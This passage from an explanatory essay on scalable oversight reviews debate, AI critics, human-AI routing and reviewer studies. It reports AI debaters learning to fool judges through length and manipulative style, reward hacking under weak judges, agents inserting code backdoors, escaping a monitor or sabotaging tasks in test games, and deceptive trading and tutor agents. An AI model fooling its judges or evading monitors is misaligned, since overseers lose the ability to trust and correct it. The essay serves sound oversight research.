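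The bottleneck disappears if AI may do the checking. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which computers can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. In the example of the reports, an hour of human checking would earn the value of six minutes of AI time.

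That need not mean poverty, because computing power could remain very valuable. In Restrepo's model, as Catalini and colleagues describe it, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, even as they become a smaller share of a rapidly growing income.

Restrepo's model suggests that people might keep some checks because they aren't important enough to justify the computing power needed to automate them. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks much of today's work may never be automated for this reason, and computing power would go instead to bottleneck work such as reducing existential risks. Making sure that powerful AI is safe would presumably count as bottleneck work, so AI would do it, and people would be more likely to keep the less important checks.

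Catalini and colleagues reply that people will be missed. They argue that AI whose work nobody has verified can use up resources while producing things that only look valuable. Their conclusions differ from Restrepo's because he assumes that computers can do all valuable work, including checking, while they assume that AI checks share the errors they are meant to catch. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI precisely enough to reason about, and describe his results as predictions about a world with AGI and abundant computing power. His results are not evidence that AI can already check its own work.

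High pay for a human checker also has a different cause in each model. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the checker is well paid because reliable verification is scarce. In Restrepo's, the checker could earn as much simply because the computers that could do the job are being used for more important work.

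## Whether checking is easier than doing, and tests with weaker judges

Economic models can put a price on a human check, but most are built on the assumption that a person with enough time could do it. That is less obvious when none of the checkers could have produced the work themselves. Most methods of scalable oversight rely on the premise that judging work is easier than doing it, which would let a weaker judge supervise a stronger worker.

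### Evaluation and generation

Jan Leike, one of the researchers who trained the simulated robot to do backflips, defends the premise that checking is easier than doing in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could not build. He thinks academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to evaluate than to produce. He allows for exceptions, such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is easy but breaking the encryption is hard. He also doubts that anyone has a good way to evaluate economic policies.

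Leike draws an analogy with computer science. Solving a large sudoku can take hours, but anyone can check a completed grid in a few minutes. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, in which case finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one.

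In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the analogy. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so we can't learn from NP whether checking is easy in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. A beginner can write one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

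Some readers of the post replied that the checker can demand a proof that the program halts, and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Another example from the comments is the product of two large primes. It is easy to compute, but confirming from the result alone that it is the product of two primes is very hard. The check becomes easy if the producer also has to supply the primes.

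This reply works where people know what would count as a proof. Nobody knows what would prove that a novel is good or that an AI system is safe, so a producer can offer only an argument. Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model's arguments more convincing without making its answers more accurate.

Wentworth worries mainly about producers who try to fool the checker. He argues that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. One commenter answered that people can delegate work as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Hidden flaws favour an attacker mostly because the defender has to look everywhere. Once someone points out a security hole, an engineer can usually confirm it quickly. The commenter cited a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden flaws, in which even laypeople could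 recognise the flaws soon after someone pointed them out.

Another reader pointed out that confirming a particular flaw exists may be easy, but confirming that no flaws remain is much harder. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know whether any remain. A meaningful chance of catching each flaw is enough when people can redo the work, but not when a single missed flaw could be catastrophic.

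AI models that write better answers also tend to be better at judging answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and again by how well they judged other models' answers, taking the preferences of GPT-4o, another AI model, as correct. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on a set of mostly technical instructions and 0.84 on a more open-ended set. These figures leave out more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o's preference depended on which answer came first. The correlations suggest that an overseer who falls far behind AI at producing work will also fall behind at judging it. They can't show whether judging is easier than writing, since every model could be better at judging than at writing, or the reverse, without changing either ranking.

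### Critics, decomposition and debate

If flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm, an AI critic can find them and a person can confirm them. Leike imagines repeating this in stages. People first evaluate tasks they can judge unaided and use their verdicts to train an assistant. They then evaluate harder tasks with its help and use those verdicts to train a better assistant, and so on. A critic might report a bug that shows up only under a complicated test, and people would then need another assistant to check the test. Leike acknowledges that people would soon depend on assistants whose work they can't evaluate directly. A model might also learn to recognise which tasks are beyond its evaluators and behave differently on those.

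People can also divide a hard task into smaller ones, an approach called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this approach with debate. An editor checking a history book for accuracy could split the job into thousands of smaller checks, each on whether a source supports a sentence, but doing them all would take far too long. In a debate, an opponent who has looked for mistakes directs the editor to the sentence most likely to be wrong.

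Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on such debates. Two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most that was true and useful. Training rewards the winner. In their example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday:

1. Alice recommends Alaska.
2. Bob recommends Bali. It sounds warmer, so the traveller now prefers Bali.
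3. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Alaska is ahead again.
4. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali back in front.

The debate ends when one side has no reply it expects to change the traveller's mind, so neither side has to list every argument about beaches and weather. If Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost, because changing her answer concedes that Bali is better than Alaska. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they say only evidence can show whether this is true in a given setting.

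The debate settles a factual question about passports but not whether warmth matters. The example assumes that the traveller can rank any two destinations once the relevant facts are known, and that ranking is an unmeasurable judgment.

### What the complexity results prove

Irving and colleagues studied what debate could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a fast computer program. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in P. If one AI supplies evidence, it can also answer those in NP. More rounds of argument and reply let it answer harder questions. If both sides play perfectly and longer questions get longer debates, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

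Counting prime numbers shows how a simple judge can settle a question that would take a long time to answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, and says that 15 are in the first half of the range and 11 in the second. The first figure is right, so her opponent, Bob, challenges the second. Alice splits that one too, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. They continue until they disagree about a single number, and doubling the range would add only one round. If that number is 91, the judge only has to check whether 91 is prime, which it isn't, because it equals 7 × 13.

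Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation consists of m simple logical operations, the judge needs at most

log₂(m) + 3

bits of information. For a million operations that is about 23 bits. The judge uses 20 to find out which step Bob chose and 3 to check that step's two inputs and its result.

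Both proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. When that power is limited, a dishonest debater can produce a long argument containing an error that the opponent has no practical way to find. Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer has the advantage even when its computing time is limited, but only for some kinds of problem.

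*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems by penalising fragile arguments. Suppose an AI agent called Alice writes a social science paper and has to show that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support one of her assumptions. She says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 examples are false. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim. Ten independent picks would expose at least one about 95% of the time.

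If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support her, a single false example would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to one mistake. This seems sensible wherever the small judgments are themselves uncertain, but it also prevents Alice from using a true argument that one mistake could overturn. Bob's chances of finding a false claim also shrink when he has to go through several layers of argument. With a one-in-four chance at each of three layers, he reaches a false claim in only one of 64 attempts on average, so the debate has to run many times.

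These proofs treat human judgment as an oracle that returns a fixed answer to any question simple enough to ask it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs without assuming more about how human judgment works. The proofs show that a few correct human judgments could settle an enormous question, but they assume that those judgments are correct. Breaking a question down may also leave a person with one that is no easier to specify. An editor who starts with whether a draft is good, for example, may end up asking whether its opening is dull.

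### Experiments with human judges

To find out whether AI help improves people's judgments, researchers need to know which judgments are right. Leike describes a method in which researchers plant a flaw in a real answer, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, and test whether they judge better with help. Saunders and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had planted subtle flaws. People found more flaws in all three when they could read a model's critiques. Leike describes the effect as still fairly subtle, and concedes that the planted flaws may not have been very hard to find.

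McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques also helped people check code written by a model, a task where running the program can show whether a bug is real. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critics in this line of work sometimes invented problems.

Early debate experiments often withheld evidence from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people and weaker models questions about a text they could not see, while the debaters could quote from it. The questions had known answers, and debate helped the judges find them. Some of that gain may have come from the quotations, since debate helped less in experiments where judges could read the text themselves.

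In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on the judges' lack of expertise rather than hiding information from them. They tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever faced US restrictions. Each question had one true and one false answer. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants answered, watched AI models argue, and then answered again.

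| What the human judges saw, and how the researchers counted answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, individual answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but people in the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would score, so some of them could have improved just by coming to doubt their first answer. Of the people who had read a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, so confidence was a useful guide. Letting people discuss the question with one another after the debate did not help.

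A debater can also win by presenting a case in a way that appeals to the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but the manipulation moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was defending the truth. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was being manipulative, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side.

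The size of that shift may not be typical, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is harder to interpret, because the study used only four stories and the speaking order within each was fixed. Liu and colleagues told the debaters to use these tricks, so they did not test whether training would produce them. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training might, since their models became more misleading without being told to.

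### Experiments with weaker models as judges

Researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person, because it is cheap and can assess thousands of debates. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried this on mathematics, coding and logic problems with known answers. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

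To find what makes the difference, Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second copy of the same model agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. A program could check every solution. Adding the critic to the proposer improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no real difference in the other two.

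Debate helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, debate needs a judge who checks claims. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so on these tasks a single independent critique helped almost as much as a full debate.

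Carro and colleagues also put their questions to AI judges. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were, although the paper's title favours human judges. The comparison with Claude isn't quite fair to the people, because the researchers deliberately recruited many who started out wrong.

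In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs and then had them discuss the debates in groups of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in groups of different models, but did not improve it in groups of seven copies of one model. The result gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' worry that AI checkers will share mistakes, and suggests that using different models can reduce the problem.

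The debaters in these experiments had not trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model against its judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model learned to solve mathematics problems with only a weaker model's verdicts as its reward, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, much like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up for much longer. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

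This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a judge from the pressure of training, but it depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs, critics learned to write ever longer critiques and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was wrong, so the researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words. They think debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default.

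### When the gap between judge and worker grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. AI models played both sides of four games. In debate, debaters tried to win over a judge on questions with known answers. In the party game Mafia, villagers tried to identify a hidden killer. In a coding game, an inspector looked for a backdoor. In a simulated company, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping. A program, the rules or an answer key settled most outcomes, but another model decided whether the AI had escaped.

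The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for its play as an overseer and as an opponent. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. They estimated how both ratings rise with a model's general ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the coding game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor.

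Engels and colleagues used these trends to model nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only about 52% of the time. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the coding game and 9.4% for the escape game, and they were even lower for stronger systems.

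These are projections from simplified games. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even so, a method that fails about half the time would be far from adequate for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

In debate, the judge has to give a verdict on the whole question, even if the answer depends on one small point. Specialists may be able to help without giving a full verdict. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that span several fields, such as a difficult diagnosis. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

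For each multiple-choice question, their method picks one option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. Usually the specialist rules it out. If each question has K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a fraction q of cases, the AI's estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. An AI that guessed at random would avoid it 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 25%. Ruling out an option provides less information than naming the right one, so the researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary ones, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. In this example, that is nearly four times as many.

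The estimates were close to the true accuracy on several benchmarks, and the same signal helped to improve AI systems. But the researchers produced the labels from answer keys, without any specialists, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. The method also works only for questions with one right answer and a fixed list of options, so an editor can't use it to choose between two good drafts.

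### Why the tests need an answer key

Leike wants test tasks to be realistic, to be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and to have some way of telling who was right, but he points out that these requirements conflict. Researchers work around this by planting flaws, choosing problems that a program can check, or using questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. Nearly all the experiments on critics and debate therefore use questions with known answers, unlike the judgments that people are most likely to keep.

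Failures in these tests probably carry over to unmeasurable judgments better than successes do. If a confident tone or a long critique sways judges even when they can check the facts, it will presumably sway them when they can't. Successes are less likely to carry over because a critic of code can point to an input that makes the program fail, but a critic of a short story has nothing so decisive. Elasky and colleagues say it is still only a hypothesis that their findings extend to such work.

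AI debaters might still help an editor who is choosing between two drafts. One could point out that the funnier draft repeats a joke the magazine ran last year, and the editor could confirm that in a minute. But if the editor then changes the verdict for reasons of taste, nobody can tell whether the debaters corrected a mistake or talked the editor out of a good decision.

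## Experiments that combine human and AI judgments

People who judge better with AI help may still judge worse than the AI alone. To find out whether people add anything, researchers have to give the same questions to people, to an AI and to some combination of the two. They call the result complementarity if the combination is more accurate than either one alone. Without complementarity, an organisation that cared only about accuracy would use the better judge alone.

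### Combinations that fall short of the better judge

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations to average results from different tasks. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

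Combining human and AI judgments brought a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. Cabrera and colleagues, for example, ran the same experiment with different kinds of question, using an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so people could overrule the AI even where it was more accurate.

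*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, covers newer systems and reports a slightly larger shortfall. In 171 comparisons, humans and AI combined did 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical participant answered about 30 questions in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues collected included such feedback. When people received both feedback and the AI's explanations, combinations outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by about 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes zero. When they received explanations without feedback, combinations did worse by 0.31. No study compared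 groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

If Berger and colleagues are right, people could become much better at working with AI on tasks where they get feedback on outcomes. An editor choosing between two drafts would benefit less because they get no such feedback.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer and then made their own decisions. Another way to combine judgments is with a router, a rule for choosing either the human's answer or the AI's for each item. The person and the AI can then work separately.

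Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a router for choosing between AI and human verdicts on whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of paid online raters was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed on a verdict. When no more than 62% agreed, they used the raters' verdict instead.

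That rule sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The gain in overall accuracy was therefore

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

which took the total to 89.3%. People were the weaker judges overall but still improved the result, because the researchers could tell roughly where the AI was weak. The true gain may be a little smaller, since they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured it.

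Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routers on 1,586 questions about reading comprehension, science, logic, facts and deception. On the 952 questions held out for testing, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routers reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether the gain was real. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router could have gained at most 8.9 points.

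### When handing questions to people helps

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions. These included whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse a task. At least three raters answered each question without help. Their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

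People trailed the AI by 3 points here and by 19 in the earlier study, but the two teams chose their questions differently. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI did much better than laypeople. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected one about finding backdoors in code because AI was right 96% of the time. Neither gap measures how people compare with AI across oversight as a whole.

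Each question has four possible outcomes:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would use the AI's answers except on the 12.7% of questions that only people got right, so it would score 78.0% (the AI's 65.3% plus 12.7%).

A real router makes mistakes. If people and the AI are both right or both wrong, it doesn't matter whose answer the router uses. Handing questions to people therefore changes the AI's score by

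(share handed over that only people get right) − (share handed over that only the AI gets right)

Handing over every question changes it by 12.7 − 15.5, a loss of 2.8 points. Now suppose the router hands over a fraction h of the questions that only people get right, and a fraction f of those that only the AI gets right. It improves on the AI if

h × 12.7 > f × 15.5

which means that h must be at least 1.22 times f. A router that chooses at random has h equal to f, so it does harm. One with h at 60% and f at 40% gains 7.6 − 6.2, or 1.4 points. In Xu and colleagues' study, only the AI was right on about 28% of questions, so h had to be more than three times f.

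The condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. Unaided people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If a newer model answered 90% of the same questions correctly, and people were still right on 36.7% of the questions it got wrong, only people would be right on 3.7% of questions and only the AI on 31.2%, so h would have to be more than eight times f. Newer models have already overtaken the study's two main models, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

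### Different mistakes and lucky guesses

Combining judges works best when they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and an AI model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. Always picking the better of two answers would have scored 78% to 79% on the test questions when pairing people with one of the models, and 75% when pairing the two models. This supports Catalini and colleagues' worry that an AI checker will miss many of another AI's mistakes, even when the two come from different companies.

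A low correlation does not prove that people know something the AI doesn't. A coin toss's errors are unrelated to anyone else's, and on yes-or-no questions it is right half the time when the AI is wrong. Sonnet scored 46.6% on the test questions about deceptive messages. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet and a coin toss would have scored about 73%, but choosing perfectly between Sonnet and people would have scored only 61.5%. Some of the 12.7% of questions that only people got right were probably lucky guesses, which no router could have identified in advance.

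Jain and colleagues' 280 sentences are better evidence of human knowledge. They were selected because the AI had low confidence about them, without regard to how people had answered, and people were more accurate than the AI on these sentences.

### Why the routers gained so little

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, and pairing of people with a model. They tried several routing rules on each and, after seeing the results, counted only the best. Even so, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone. Some combinations did help. Pairing Sonnet with unaided people and always using the more confident answer raised accuracy across all the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect selection between the two answers would have reached 79.1%.

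The routers mostly relied on confidence, which was a weak guide. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance.

Adjusting the confidence scores does not solve this problem. If a model reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, researchers can relabel each 90% as 60%. The new score is accurate on average, but a router still cannot use it to separate right answers from wrong ones.

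The missed corrections included some of the most important ones for safety. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people would have refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, so a router based on consistency kept that answer. Across the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, the routers based on consistency and those based on a question's content all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. In the other five datasets, they all missed only 3% or 4%.

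The content-based routers came from patterns that Xu and colleagues had noticed. In conversations with an AI tutor that had a hidden aim, people caught the tutor's attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for an AI router. The router scored about 5 points higher than the AI alone on deceptive messages but about 7 points lower on cultural knowledge, and it did no better than the AI alone across the eight datasets. The patterns had looked convincing to researchers who already knew the answers, but they did little to help predict who would be right on new questions.

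### Deception, unsafe actions and values

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the percentage of test questions each method got right in Shi and colleagues' study.

| Task | People | Sonnet | More confident of the two | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive messages | 46.9 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| Spotting sabotage by AI agents | About 61 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 84.9 |
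| Refusing unsafe household tasks | 84.7 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| Guessing which reply a user preferred | 46.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.2 | 83.7 |
| Looking up facts | 80.4 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| Bias and fairness (58 questions) | 37.9 | 84.5 | 79.3 | 91.4 |

People had their clearest advantage on the household tasks. When the instructions named the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Asking people about every household task would have worked better than the router. But Gemini scored 83.6% on the same set, almost matching people, so the human advantage depended heavily on which model people were checking.

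Some questions asked whether a report from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips was deceptive. Sonnet wrongly labeled 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people made this mistake on only two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. People were much more accurate overall, but an overseer whose main job is to catch deception might prefer Sonnet.

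The answer keys for deception are also questionable. For the sabotage task, the key appears to record whether an agent completed its hidden assignment, so an agent that tried and failed can count as innocent. Shi and colleagues read a transcript in which raters had apparently been wrong to follow an AI's warning, and found the data theft that the AI had described.

On the values task, raters saw two chatbot replies and judged which one the original user had preferred. They did worse than chance, perhaps partly because they could not see the earlier conversation. Jain and colleagues' argument that people are right by definition about human preferences applies only to the person who has the preference. A paid rater has to guess, as an AI does. The result is therefore little evidence about whether people should decide what an AI system aims for.

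The raters in all three studies were crowd workers, and specialists might have done better. On graduate-level science questions, for instance, Xu and colleagues' raters were right 44% of the time and the AI 68%. In the older experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to whether a human and an AI together beat the better of the two alone. This gives some reason to doubt that recruiting experts would be enough, though few of those experiments tested the kind of work an overseer of advanced AI would do.

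### How AI suggestions change human verdicts

Shi and colleagues also gave some raters help from an AI. In one version, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could edit. Neither version changed overall accuracy much, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions.

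The overall figures don't show how much the set of questions people got right changed. With suggested answers, accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy on the questions it got right rose by 7.3 points. With smaller questions, accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Sonnet got 34.7% of questions wrong, so suggested answers cut the share of questions that only people got right from 12.7% to about 7.1% (34.7% × 0.206). The score of a perfect router would fall from 78.0% to 72.4%.

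One of the trading agent's reports shows how this happened. The agent told its manager that it had received insider tips and had considered them, so the report was honest according to the answer key. All three unaided raters also called it honest. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers and an argument that the agent was hiding its real reasons. All three raters who saw the suggestions called the report deceptive, and on average they were less confident than the unaided raters. Routing the question to people because Sonnet was uncertain would have produced the right answer only if those people had not seen Sonnet's suggestions.

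Listing the correct answer did not help raters much either. On some questions about deceptive messages, Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. In these cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

The researchers did not assign raters to these conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from the raters. The AI assistants also lacked the web search that the models had when answering factual questions on their own, which probably explains part of a 26-point fall in accuracy at looking up facts.

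Other forms of help had different effects on individual raters' accuracy. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with raters who had no help.

| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations, without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| The same evidence with the AI's reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | About +15 | Significant fall |
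| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Smaller questions (Xu and colleagues) | −7.7, not significant | +1.2, not significant |
| Up to three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +10.7 | −12.6 |
| Smaller questions, many already answered (Shi and colleagues) | +17.5 | −10.8 |

Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict is the kind of help that most plausibly preserved their independent corrections. Xu and colleagues found no measurable harm from showing people the AI's suggested answers, but they tested this only on the questions where the AI was least confident. When the AI was wrong on those questions, unaided people answered correctly only 19.3% of the time, so there were few corrections for the suggestions to prevent. Participants who saw a wrong suggestion still adopted it 61% of the time.

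Splitting a question into smaller ones can also remove the judgment that matters. In one of Xu and colleagues' conversations, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI assistant divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Answers assembled from smaller questions like these were wrong on every deception item in the test. A person reading the whole conversation might have noticed something wrong without being able to say what to look for.

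When Jain and colleagues showed raters evidence but no verdict, the raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and the router's overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. In the earlier tests, having the AI argue both sides had made no clear difference.

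Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own verdict before showing them the AI's. None of these three studies tested this, but it would at least leave a record of what people thought before the AI influenced them. Showing people only the AI's evidence, without its verdict, may be harder on matters of taste, where most of the evidence is in the work itself.

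## Evidence from workplaces, and whether judges keep their skill

In most experiments, raters judge unfamiliar material for a short time. Some companies employ people to review AI output every day, and a few have recorded how well these reviewers do, how much of it they still read, and how their verdicts compare with an AI judge's.

### Reviewers and an AI judge on live traffic

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta reviews AI agents that talk to customers on behalf of businesses. A reviewer decides whether the customer got what they asked for. If not, the reviewer decides whether the agent failed or the business had never supplied the necessary information. Reviewers have to consult each business's documents, because a promise to deliver within three days may be true for one business and false for another.

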